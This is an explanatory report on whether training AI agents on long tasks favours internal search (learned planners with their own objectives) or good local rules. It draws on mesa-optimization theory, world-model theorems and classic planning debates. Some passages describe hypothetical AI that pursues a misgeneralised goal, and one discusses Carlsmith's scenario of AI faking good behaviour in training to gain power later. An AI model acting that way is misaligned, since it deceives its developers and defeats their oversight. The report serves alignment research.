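# Do Long Agent Tasks Select for Internal Search, or for Good Local Rules?

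## What internal search is, and what makes a task long

Internal search is computation inside a neural network that generates candidate plans or actions, evaluates their consequences and picks among them. Chess programs search because programmers wrote the search procedure. A network that learns from examples or rewards might learn to search without being programmed to, and AI safety researchers have worried about this for years. The worry has become more practical as companies train language models to work as agents that edit files, run programs, browse the web and take hundreds of steps before anyone scores the result. Does that kind of training favour networks that search, or networks that only follow good local rules?

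### Reinforcement learning in brief

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. For an agent repairing a faulty program, it is the current code plus whatever the agent has seen so far. An *action* is one thing the agent can do next, such as opening a file or running the tests. The environment responds to each action with a new state until the attempt, called an *episode*, ends. The *reward* is a number that the training set-up assigns to what happened, which might be 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the agent's mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high reward more likely.

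The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. This can differ greatly from the immediate reward. Opening the right file earns the repair agent no immediate reward, but may have a high value because it makes a later fix likely. An action's value also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, this is the optimal value, which textbooks write as $Q^*(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$.

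These definitions don't specify how the policy chooses its action. The policy could be a lookup table or a planning procedure, and both earn the same reward if they produce the same actions.

### Tuned rules and search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the distinction between internal search and good local rules its usual form. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search was done by its designer. Similarly, training can search possible networks and select one that only applies finely tuned heuristics.

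Their example of a task that needs no search is tic-tac-toe. A player can play perfectly by following a short list of rules: complete a line if possible, block the opponent's line if necessary, and a few more for positions with two threats at once. Another player could reach the same moves by listing the free squares, imagining each reply and each reply to that, and choosing a square that never leads to a loss. Someone watching the games might not be able to tell the two players apart. Good results on a task therefore can't show on their own whether a network searches, because that depends on how the network works internally.

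The paper also calls training the *base optimizer* and the criterion it selects by, such as expected reward, the *base objective*. A trained network that itself runs an optimization process is a *mesa-optimizer* (the paper derives "mesa" from the Greek for "below"), and the criterion it searches by is its *mesa-objective*. The main example is a learned planner, a trained network that chooses actions by internal search though nobody programmed it to. The alternative is a *local rule*, a learned mapping from the present situation to a good next action without comparing future courses of action.

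The difference matters for safety because a searcher has its own criterion, which may differ from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" score identically throughout training, so training doesn't favor either goal. If the agent's mesa-objective is redness, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it will use all the skill it learned to reach the red objects. That skill is dangerous because a planner of this kind can work out new ways to reach the wrong goal in situations that training never covered.

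Researchers disagree about how much of this danger depends on search. Abram Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a searcher and a non-searcher are equally concerning if they are equally effective. Demski also doubts that a clean line separates them, because brute-force search shades into heuristic search, then into methods like Newton's that exploit a problem's structure, then into direct calculation, decision trees and lookup tables. These are fair points, and Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. But Demski's essay also gives a reason to care about internals. If a system with no explicitly represented goal learns one bad behaviour, there is little reason to expect its next one to work toward the same end. Search over plans needs some criterion for ranking them, which makes a learned planner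 an obvious place to look for an explicitly represented goal.

### Memory, prediction and search

At least three abilities could keep an agent on course for several hours, even when it looks as if it must be planning. People often treat evidence for one of these abilities as evidence for another.

One is keeping track of state, which means knowing how things stand after a long series of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 paper by Li, Guo and Andreas, studied language models that had to work out the final arrangement of a set of items after a sequence of permutations (reshufflings). The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles an "associative scan", which combines neighbouring changes into larger ones instead of replaying the whole sequence item by item. The other first uses an easily computed feature, whether the overall permutation is odd or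 even, to rule out some of the answers, and then applies a scan to what remains. Neither mechanism compares what would happen under different actions, and there is only one correct arrangement to report, so ruling out answers here is only a bit like search.

A predictive model of the environment is something more: it gives the likely next state for any action, including actions the agent never takes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that sufficiently general agents must have one. Their agent receives goals made of sub-goals in order, up to some number $n$, and succeeds at each goal at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent. The proof offers the agent either-or goals and looks at which option it goes for. A competent agent leans towards the option with better odds, so enough of these choices reveal the odds themselves.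 If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a fifty-fifty transition and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and about 0.053 when it can handle 201. So agents that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. For myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that every state is reachable from every other, so no move can trap it permanently. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), drops the first assumption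 and extends the result to less general agents.

This theorem holds for any policy that performs well enough, however it works inside, so it doesn't prove that long tasks produce planners. An enormous table listing a good action for every state and goal would satisfy it without doing any search. The theorem also concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, which is a stronger condition than finishing one long task.

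Search over plans is the third ability. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, separates it from prediction by role. The world model is descriptive and approximates how states change, while the planner is normative and chooses actions to serve an objective. Either can be replaced without changing the other. Weather emulators and video generators predict without planning. *Selection vs Control*, Demski's reply to the 2019 paper, uses a guided missile as an example closer to an agent. The missile may use a simple model of where its target is heading, but it probably steers by formula without comparing flight paths (Demski is unsure about real missiles). Demski calls this *control*, which means following a single path and correcting it from feedback. *Selection* means trying several options and keeping the best. A chess program does both, because it plays only one real game but searches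 through imagined ones before each move.

### Task length and decision depth

*Task length* is how long a task takes, measured in agent steps or in the time a skilled human would need. *Decision depth* is how many steps ahead an agent must look to tell a good next action from a bad one. People often use "long-horizon" for both, and much of the disagreement over planning comes from switching between the two meanings.

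Suppose an agent spends 300 steps looking for a bug in a large program. It runs the tests, reads an error message, opens the file named in the message, changes a line and runs the tests again. A bad edit usually shows up at the next test run, and the agent can restore the earlier code with version control. The task is long, but its decision depth is perhaps one or two at most steps. Length still makes the task harder, because if each step had a 1% chance of an error that nobody could repair, only about 5% of 300-step attempts would succeed. The agent therefore needs to be reliable and able to recover from mistakes, but it could be very good at both without ever comparing two plans.

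In another puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a walled room onto marked squares and can never pull them. The solution takes 12 moves. On the second push, the player leaves a box in a doorway, which looks harmless, and then makes several more moves that look good. Around the tenth move, the player discovers that the last box has to go through that doorway, which can't be cleared. The second push had created a *dead end*, a state from which the player can no longer reach the goal. This task is much shorter than the bug hunt, but its decision depth is close to ten.

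Decision depth depends partly on what the agent already knows. A beginner might push a box into a corner and discover only much later that it is stuck for good. An experienced player has a rule against such pushes and sees the problem at once, so the rule makes a deep decision shallow. Planning theory has a related formal measure, the effective horizon, which accounts for how the agent would fill in the later steps.

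### What makes a task locally greedy

A greedy policy scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. The claim that most long tasks can be done one good step at a time means that greedy policies succeed at them. If any score is allowed, this is true of every task. When the score is the optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$, the greedy choice is optimal by definition, in chess and the box puzzle as much as in the bug hunt. That score already accounts for the action's future consequences, so the claim needs to restrict which scores count.

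Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, study greedy policies whose score may be unrelated to long-run reward, such as a language model's rating of how plausible the next step is. They prove that if action $a$ scores higher than action $b$ in some state, there is an environment in which the greedy policy gets no reward while the best policy gets an arbitrarily large reward. They also prove that in some environments a single step of simulated lookahead achieves the best result, while choosing by step-wise scores gets no reward.

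In the first proof, Wang and colleagues start with a fixed score and then construct an environment to defeat it. During training, the score instead adapts to a fixed environment, so an agent that spent thousands of episodes in one of these trap environments could learn to rate $b$ above $a$. Wang and colleagues grant something close to this when they describe reinforcement learning as planning done offline and stored in the model's parameters. The proof shows that no fixed score works in every environment, but it leaves open whether a particular family of tasks has a good score that training could find.

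A task has *locally greedy structure* when an agent can succeed by choosing each step using only a score that takes little compute to calculate. The claim applies to what training produces only if the score is also easy to learn.

A score counts as easy to compute only if the network obtains it without simulating and comparing futures. Otherwise a learned planner would count as greedy, since it too ends by taking the action it rates highest. In the bug hunt, a rough score might combine the number of failing tests with whether the last error message points to the open file. This score is easy to compute and works most of the time. It fails when the right repair is a redesign that breaks ten tests before it fixes any, unless the agent has also learned to recognise such cases.

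"Easy to learn" is a separate condition, as the box puzzle shows. If every episode uses the same room, the agent can memorise the right push for each position during training, and the puzzle becomes locally greedy for that agent. But memorised positions are nearly useless when the room changes every episode, and the agent then needs either general rules for recognising trouble early or some way of working out the consequences of a push. So a task can be more or less locally greedy, depending on the range of tasks it belongs to, the size of the network and the amount of training.

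### The dispute

Some researchers argue that training on longer and longer tasks will reward networks that plan internally, and so may produce learned planners with their own objectives. Others reply that length alone does not reward planning, because an agent can do most long tasks by taking the step that looks best at the time and using feedback from the environment to correct its mistakes.

This report calls these the *planner view* and the *local-rules view*. A third position, the *written-search view*, is that search does help with some tasks but will happen in text. Language models can produce *written reasoning* before they act, listing options and comparing them in words. The network then has less need to make the whole comparison in a single *forward pass*, which is one run from input to output token, with no written record of the intermediate steps. If this view is right, people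 could read a good part of the planning, provided that the text reflects what actually drives the choice.

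## The case that longer tasks select for learned planners

The best-known argument for the planner view, made by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, is that training will favour search when tasks vary a lot from one episode to the next, or when good behaviour would take too much space to store directly. That argument isn't about long tasks, but other writers have since given reasons to expect training on long tasks in particular to favour search.

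### Who does the optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits of *optimization power*. Ruling out half of the remaining candidate policies takes one bit, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten. Reaching a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, but training doesn't have to supply all of them. Training can select finely tuned rules, or it can find a network that does some of the choosing itself while it acts.

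Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of the time to learn tuned rules rather than search. Developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, so it made sense to do most of the optimization during training. Chess, Go and shogi seemed to be exceptions, because the best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which looks through possible moves, the replies to each and so on. The researchers guessed that a network trained only to estimate the value of chess moves would have to learn something like tree search to play well, at least with realistic limits on computation.

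One argument that longer tasks select for learned planners is that they lead to more varied situations. A chess game, for example, soon reaches a position that never came up in training. A learned rule has to work across all the positions the network might encounter, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one. Search also adapts immediately to a new position, whereas training can fix a bad rule only after the network has played badly.

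### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of this. Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, such as $N$ mazes or $N$ programs to repair, and each needs a completely different policy. Training applies $P$ bits of optimization power in total, where $P$ is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network applies $x$ bits of its own by searching each time it faces an instance. Finding a network that can search this well uses $f(x)$ of the $P$ bits, which leaves $P - f(x)$ for tuning rules.

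A rule that helps with one instance is useless for the others, so training has to divide those remaining bits among all $N$ instances. The network's own $x$ bits don't need dividing, because the network spends all of them on the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore gets $(P - f(x))/N$ bits from tuning and $x$ bits from search. If training settles on the amount of search that makes this total largest, that amount is

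$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P.$$

One more bit of search adds one bit to every instance but takes $f'(x)$ bits away from tuning, or $f'(x)/N$ bits per instance. If each extra bit of search takes more from tuning than the last, it is best to add search until $f'(x) = N$ or the budget runs out.

The paper doesn't specify $f$. If, for example, $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, then $f'(x) = 2x$, which gives $x^* = N/2$ as long as the budget allows it.

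| Instances ($N$) | Bits from search ($x^*$) | Bits from tuning, per instance | Search's share of the total | Total if the network never searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

With 10 instances, search adds almost nothing. With 200, training does best by putting its entire budget into building a searcher.

Task length doesn't appear in the formula, so tasks of 3 steps and 300 steps get the same answer if $N$ and $P$ are the same. With the training budget held fixed, a longer task favours search only if it multiplies the number of distinct situations. It may well do so, because over 300 steps in an unfamiliar program, an agent's early choices lead to many different later situations, and each might need its own response. But the agent might instead meet the same few kinds of situation a hundred times as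 it runs the tests, reads the error and edits the line.

Longer episodes also take more computing, so a company with a fixed amount of it can run fewer of them. If this halved $P$ to 5,000 with $N = 100$, search would still supply 50 bits, but tuning would supply only 25, and search's share would rise to two thirds. If the company instead trained ten times as much on the same 100 instances, search's share would fall to about 5%. So the model's prediction depends on the variety of instances relative to the amount of training, which is hard to infer from a task's length.

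Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. The most important is that instances have nothing in common, and the next section covers what happens when they share rules. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration. Plants face a very varied world with simple responses that evolution tuned for them, while animals with nervous systems can work out their own responses. This supports the point about variety, but it's awkward for an argument from length, because a tree can live for centuries on simple responses.

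If variety in training tasks is what selects for learned planners, developers could make them less likely by keeping each system's tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialised AI services instead of one general system. Companies that train one model on coding, browsing and office work are doing the opposite, however long the individual tasks are.

### Search as compression

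The other 2019 argument is that a network can compress complicated behaviour by searching, because it then stores a method for finding the right actions instead of the actions themselves. This matters when a task needs very complicated behaviour, because training tends to favour networks with simpler descriptions.

The paper's example is a network that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. Suppose the maze has 1,000 forks, each with a left and a right branch. Memorising the route could take 1,000 bits. A general method for finding paths takes the same number of bits to store however big the maze is. So a training process with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

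A longer route takes more space to memorise, while a search method takes the same space however long the route is. This makes compression a better argument than variety for someone worried specifically about long tasks. The argument still requires the route to be irregular, because a few words can describe hundreds of repetitive steps, as in "Run the tests, fix the first error, repeat". A local rule can also be a compact way through a maze. If all the walls are connected, an agent can find the exit by keeping one hand on the wall, and that rule takes very little space to store.

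Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how strongly real training prefers short descriptions. They also mention two pressures against search, its running time and the difficulty of reaching it through gradual training, which the next section discusses.

### What length itself might add

The simplest argument from length is that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among $A$ actions at each of $T$ steps has $A^T$ possible sequences. With ten actions, there are 100,000 sequences for five steps and $10^{50}$ for fifty. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of the sequences for a long task, so on this argument the agent has to learn to work out good ones for itself.

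The number of possible action sequences does grow exponentially with task length, but this doesn't favour search over rules. A policy needs one action for each *state*, and there may be far fewer states than sequences. An agent walking on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has about $10^{30}$ fifty-step sequences but only 100 squares to learn a move for. A network that searched by checking every sequence would face the same exponential growth each time it acted. This growth therefore rules out brute force, both in training and inside the network, but it doesn't rule out selective search or good rules.

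Delayed reward provides a better argument for learned planners. If an agent takes 300 actions and then receives one score, you can't tell from the score which actions contributed to it, so training has to compare many episodes. An agent that can predict the results of its actions should need fewer episodes, because it can tell good plans from bad ones without trying them all.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a claim of this kind in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They describe a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent designed with one learned model that predicts how its environment changes and another that predicts reward. At each step, PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts the outcome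 of each and estimates the reward. They point out that a single network without these separate parts could learn to do something similar in its weights and activations. They cite studies that found signs of this in small game-playing networks, including some for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which a later section covers.

They leave open how much existing networks plan in this way, and argue only that such planning will become much more extensive. Their reasons are that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data and that people rely on it in many domains, "especially ones which feature dependencies over long time horizons". They conclude that developers will build architectures that can support planning, and that training will push policies to develop goals of their own.

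This argument depends on data being limited. A company that can cheaply run millions of simulated episodes needs a data-efficient agent less than one whose every episode takes a day and costs real money. Very long tasks tend to be expensive to repeat, so the argument probably gets stronger as tasks get longer. It also depends on the task having long-range dependencies. A 300-step task has them only if early choices affect which later choices are good, and this property is much closer to decision depth than to task length.

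Ngo and colleagues also use long tasks to explain why a learned goal might be *broadly scoped*, meaning it covers long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They think such goals may appear if developers train policies directly on tasks "with long time horizons or with many available strategies", such as novel scientific research or running a large organisation. This claim is about what an agent would plan for, and doesn't by itself give a reason to expect the agent to plan.

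Hubinger and colleagues mention two more things that could make search easier for an agent on a long task. The first is memory, because a network that can save and recall intermediate results can spread a search over many steps instead of finishing it before the next output. In language models, part of that memory is written text, which is relevant to the written-search view. The second is the presence of people. An agent that has to predict how a customer or a colleague will respond may need to represent how people plan, and it might reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. This suggestion is speculative, but many long office tasks do involve predicting people.

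### The demand for long-term results

The remaining argument from task length is about what developers want. Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, discusses it in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Carlsmith worries most about goals that extend beyond the training episode, and thinks that training systems to pursue long-term goals makes these more likely. Developers will plausibly have strong reasons to train systems this way anyway, because they want them to optimize for things like "my company being as profitable as possible in a year".

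Even training on short conversations can have long-term aims. A company that trains a model not to help build bombs wants it to refuse whether the bomb would go off tomorrow or in ten years.

But Carlsmith doubts that long-term results always need a system with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. They have an AI that aims only to get a good score for the next step it suggests. If they can recognise good suggestions, they can reward the AI for them, follow them one at a time and perhaps end up with the billion. The AI applies a lot of intelligence to the long-term plan, but only to get a good short-term score. Carlsmith thinks much safety research could work like this, with AI systems looking for bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers under supervision.

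Carlsmith lists several problems with this method. People may be unable to judge the steps in the hardest tasks, and developers may lack the control over a system's goals that the method needs. The method may also be less commercially competitive than training a long-horizon agent directly. Carlsmith thinks people might well train systems with long-term goals even where they could avoid it.

The example shows that how far ahead an AI's goal lies doesn't determine whether the AI searches. An AI that suggests excellent next steps towards a billion dollars may search intensively in every forward pass, although its own goal is only the next score. An agent with a goal for next year could also pursue it through learned rules. Commercial demand for long-term results is therefore a good reason to expect companies to train on long tasks, but the claim that this training produces internal search still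 depends on the other arguments.

### Storing every reaction: Ginsberg and Chapman

Planning researchers argued over a similar question thirty years before the 2019 paper. In the 1980s some of them proposed agents that would never plan while acting. One proposal was the *universal plan*, a table that lists an action in advance for every situation the agent could meet. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, 1989) that such a table would be impossibly large.

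If an agent has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur, it can face $2^n$ situations. Even if its only choice in each situation is whether to act, there are $2^{2^n}$ different universal plans. Ginsberg finds that at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+1}$ circuits can be built from $g$ logic gates. There are too few small circuits to cover all the plans, so a typical plan needs on the order of $2^n$ gates. The number of situations is about a million with twenty sensors and about a trillion with forty.

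Ginsberg also argued, more intuitively, that an agent that only looks up reactions can try a new approach only if someone foresaw the need for it. His example came from Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan" and had described an agent stacking blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. An agent following a table can put a block back each time. A person would soon try something else, perhaps carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice might depend on whose baby it is.

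Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to *arbitrary* functions. The same counting argument would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that makes most distinctions irrelevant. A little memory also helps, because the agent can then react to more than its current sensor readings.

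Chapman backed this up with a program. Ginsberg's example was an agent that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack it sees, and he ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ configurations. Its control circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead has no world model. It keeps track of a few marked points in the scene: the next block to copy, a loose block with the same letter, and the top of the pile on that loose block. It clears the pile onto the table one block at a time, moves the loose block into place and goes up to the next letter.

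Blockhead is a strong counterexample to the idea that handling a huge number of situations requires either a huge table or a planner. But its 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter on request. Ginsberg had already criticized another researcher's solution for using sensors designed for the puzzle, though Chapman anticipates this objection by saying that nearly all of Blockhead's visual operations are general-purpose. The blocks puzzle also has no dead ends, because the agent can put any block on the table and pick it up again later.

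Ginsberg conceded that approximate tables were acceptable for video games, and he did not object to preparing in advance for every reasonably likely contingency. Chapman conceded that many tasks need plans, and that Pengi, an earlier game-playing program built on the same principles, could not recognize certain kinds of novel situation. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* justifies the tables as a trade-off that uses more storage to save time when the agent acts.

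A trained policy makes the same trade, with the network's parameters as the storage. Ginsberg counts arbitrary functions, for which knowing the right action in one situation doesn't help with the next. Hubinger and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2019 toy model, where every instance needs a completely distinct policy, so Chapman's reply applies to their model too. Some tasks may come close to meeting this assumption. Ginsberg thought chess did, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely. The assumption is much less plausible for a year of routine bug fixes.

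### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Unlike these arguments, the theorem of Richens and colleagues, described earlier, proves that longer goals force a network to learn something in particular. It shows that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. The details of the proof show which kind of length the result depends on.

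An observer can estimate the unknown probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another by giving the agent goals that work like bets. With its first move, the agent bets on whether the action will lead to the second state *at most* $k$ times or *more than* $k$ times in $m$ tries. It then has to take the action $m$ times, returning to the first state before each try, and it wins if the bet was correct. A competent agent bets on "more than" when $k$ is small and "at most" when $k$ is large. The switch comes near $k = mP$, so dividing the switching point by $m$ gives an estimate of $P$.

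In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes gives an example with a true probability of 0.35, 20 trials and an agent that succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible one. The estimated probability is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, depending on how the agent chooses between the two bets when they are close.

For a fifty-fifty transition and $\delta = 0.1$, the original theorem's error bound is about 0.75 at $n = 2$, which is uninformative because no estimate of a fifty-fifty chance can be wrong by more than 0.5. At $n = 50$ the bound is about 0.11. If its goals are long enough, even a poor agent has to know a lot. With $\delta = 0.9$, so that the agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, the bound still falls to 0.1 at $n = 501$.

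Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 1%, then at $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the permitted error is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the transition as impossible. This gap matters for long tasks, because an accident with a 1% chance at each step will probably happen at some point in a few hundred steps.

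Richens and colleagues prove the companion theorem about myopic agents by constructing an agent that behaves perfectly whatever the true value of a transition probability. Together, the two results are the best evidence that length itself matters, because they show that an agent needs a world model for long sequences of sub-goals but not for goals one step away.

The conditions are also less demanding than they look. The proof uses only $n$ composite goals, a tiny part of the full set. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

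Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the full state also covers agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. For agents that don't randomise and can see the full state, goals offering two alternatives are enough, with an error that shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$. Two other papers from 2026 point in a similar direction. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that doing well *on average* at certain families of prediction tasks forces an agent to carry predictive internal state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what an agent's memory must contain when it has to infer which environment it is in.

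### From world model to search

One problem with using this result to support the planner view is that it assumes competence across many goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions only from the current state and the goal cannot meet a fixed standard at every depth. For any $\delta$ below 1, it will fall short on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore replaces the single guarantee with one for each transition, based on goals that test only that transition. For a fifty-fifty transition with $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new bound is about 0.04, which is tighter than the original 0.11, but it covers only transitions that the agent demonstrably handles well.

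This probably describes an agent trained on long tasks better. Lu and colleagues point out that success on a website often depends on a single step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product. An agent can know that step well and be completely wrong about parts of the environment it never relies on. Training on one kind of long task may therefore produce only a few accurate fragments of a world model, covering what the agent needs to succeed.

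The $n$ in these theorems also doesn't measure decision depth. Cifuentes notes that in the partially observed case, an agent can achieve the proof's goals as well as possible by placing its bet and then moving at random, because with no time limit it will eventually return to the right state. The agent only has to reason at the first step, when it judges which bet is more likely to win, and that takes some arithmetic with probabilities rather than a comparison of routes. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed as well as success might make the result false. So a goal can have hundreds of sub-goals and require a good world model, yet need no lookahead after the first move.

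The theorems also assume that the environment has no dead ends, so they don't apply to the box puzzle. Agents in environments with dead ends may still have world models, but the theorems don't prove that they do, even though a planner would benefit most from a world model there.

Having a world model is not the same as searching with it, but someone who holds the planner view can argue that the first makes the second easier. If training on varied long goals has already forced a network to learn what its actions do, search can build on that knowledge, and the cost $f(x)$ in the toy model should fall. Suppose it fell to a quarter of its earlier value, $f(x) = x^2/4$. With 100 instances, the best amount of search would rise from 50 bits to 200, and search's share of the total would rise from 40% to 100%.

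This is a reasonable argument, and probably the strongest way to connect the theorems to search. It depends on the network storing its model in a form it can use to predict the result of an action it hasn't taken. The theorems don't establish this, because a network could place every bet correctly using a separate rule for each kind of bet, without any component that predicts the next state.

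## The case that local rules and environment feedback are enough

An agent that can run a program can make a change, look at the result and decide on the next change, without having to predict what the program will do. According to the local-rules view, most long tasks offer feedback like this at almost every step, so training on them mainly rewards agents that read the feedback well and know a good response to it.

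### One long task, step by step

Suppose an agent has to upgrade the payment library in an online shop's software. The new version works a little differently, so 40 of the shop's 600 tests fail. The agent follows one rule, which is to read the first error, make the most likely fix and run the tests again.

The first error message gives the file and line where a function called "charge", which accepts only two inputs, received three. The agent doesn't need to remember how the shop is built, because the files record that and the message identifies the relevant one. It deletes the third input and runs the tests.

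Now 31 tests fail. The agent doesn't have to judge whether its edit was good, because the test results show that. The first error is now that an amount of money has no currency. The deleted input was the currency, and according to the library's documentation, each amount must now include it. The agent adds the currency to the amounts, and 12 tests still fail.

The next error is about refunds. The agent edits a function that many parts of the shop use, and failures jump to 55. It restores the earlier version from version control, which returns the count to 12, and the failed attempt stays in its record. A narrower fix reduces the failures to 9. The agent saves this version and moves on to the next error.

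A coding task might take 300 steps without the agent ever having to predict what the program will look like ten edits later. The files serve as its memory, the tests check its work, and after each test run it starts again on a slightly smaller problem of the same kind.

If a job consists of 40 repairs with five plausible fixes each, there are $5^{40}$, or about $10^{28}$, combinations of fixes, but an agent that can test each repair separately needs at most 200 trials.

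Trying fixes and keeping the ones that work is a kind of search, and it counts as selection in Demski's sense. But the agent tries the fixes on real files and evaluates them by running tests, so the network itself only has to propose a reasonable next edit.

### What the method relies on

The agent needs informative feedback soon after each step. If no test covers refunds in foreign currencies, the agent could break those refunds and still see 600 tests pass. A customer might report the problem a month later, when nothing connects the report to the edit that caused the problem.

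Mistakes also have to be repairable. Version control can restore a file, but it can't unsend an email or recover a deleted database that has no backup.

Finally, the agent must be able to finish the parts one at a time, without later repairs undoing earlier ones. If the shop's program stores money in an unsuitable way, the agent may keep patching errors when the program needs a redesign.

Much human work meets these conditions fairly well, partly because people arranged it that way. Programmers write tests, keep backups and divide programs into modules because they can't foresee the effects of every change either. An agent that takes over such work also inherits the arrangements that make the work manageable without much foresight.

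### Simon's ant and Brooks's robots

The idea that a simple rule can produce complicated behaviour in a complicated environment is much older than language models. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated it in *The Psychology of Thinking* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant knows roughly where home is but can't foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it comes and its path is full of turns. *Une fourmi sur la plage* (Volken, 2001) opens with Simon's conclusion that the ant is quite simple and that its behaviour looks complex mostly because of its surroundings.

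The same goes for the payments upgrade. A log of the agent's 300 steps would look intricate, and a reader might think the agent had carried out a clever plan, although most of the intricacy came from the shop's code. Simon also saw the weakness of the ant's method: "It is easy to trap him into deep detours." An ant that always heads roughly homeward gets stuck in an obstacle shaped like a long pocket.

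The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on a similar idea. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes mobile robots controlled by layers of simple behaviours. His best-known slogan is that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking at the room doesn't need a stored description of it, which can be wrong or out of date.

Brooks accepted some internal representations, though people often think he rejected them all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of his work, quotes his reply that robots can have "representations which are partial models of the world". He did reject explicit representations of goals inside the machine. This matters for the safety argument because a mesa-objective, in the 2019 sense, is an explicit representation of a goal.

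Brooks thought AI research should be based on robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, partly because experiments with software are cheaper and need less expertise. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model also suits software better than it suits a room, because an agent can try something that might go wrong on a copy of a program and then throw the copy away.

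Richens and colleagues present their theorem about world models partly as an answer to Brooks. But they point out that people often generalize with fast heuristics instead of deliberate planning, so an agent could know a lot about what its actions do and still choose them by rule.

### Does planning far ahead pay?

Feedback is most valuable when prediction is difficult. Suppose an agent predicts the result of each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A ten-step forecast will then be entirely correct about 35% of the time, and a 30-step forecast about 4%. An agent that checks the result after every step only has to predict the next one correctly. A planner can also check and revise its plan after each step, but then the later parts of each plan contribute less.

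Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply this kind of reasoning to companies and countries. They think skill at processing information has diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. Predictions get worse further into the future, until no one can beat a simple baseline that a much less sophisticated forecaster could also use. Their main example is the weather, where elaborate numerical models are most useful days to weeks ahead and lose their advantage beyond that.

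Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser recommends decisions and explains how each would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy whose steps don't each make measurable progress, so people have to trust it blindly. Such a strategy would be like a queen sacrifice in chess that only a huge tree of moves and replies can justify. They see little or no evidence that such strategies are worth much in the real world, which is far less predictable than chess.

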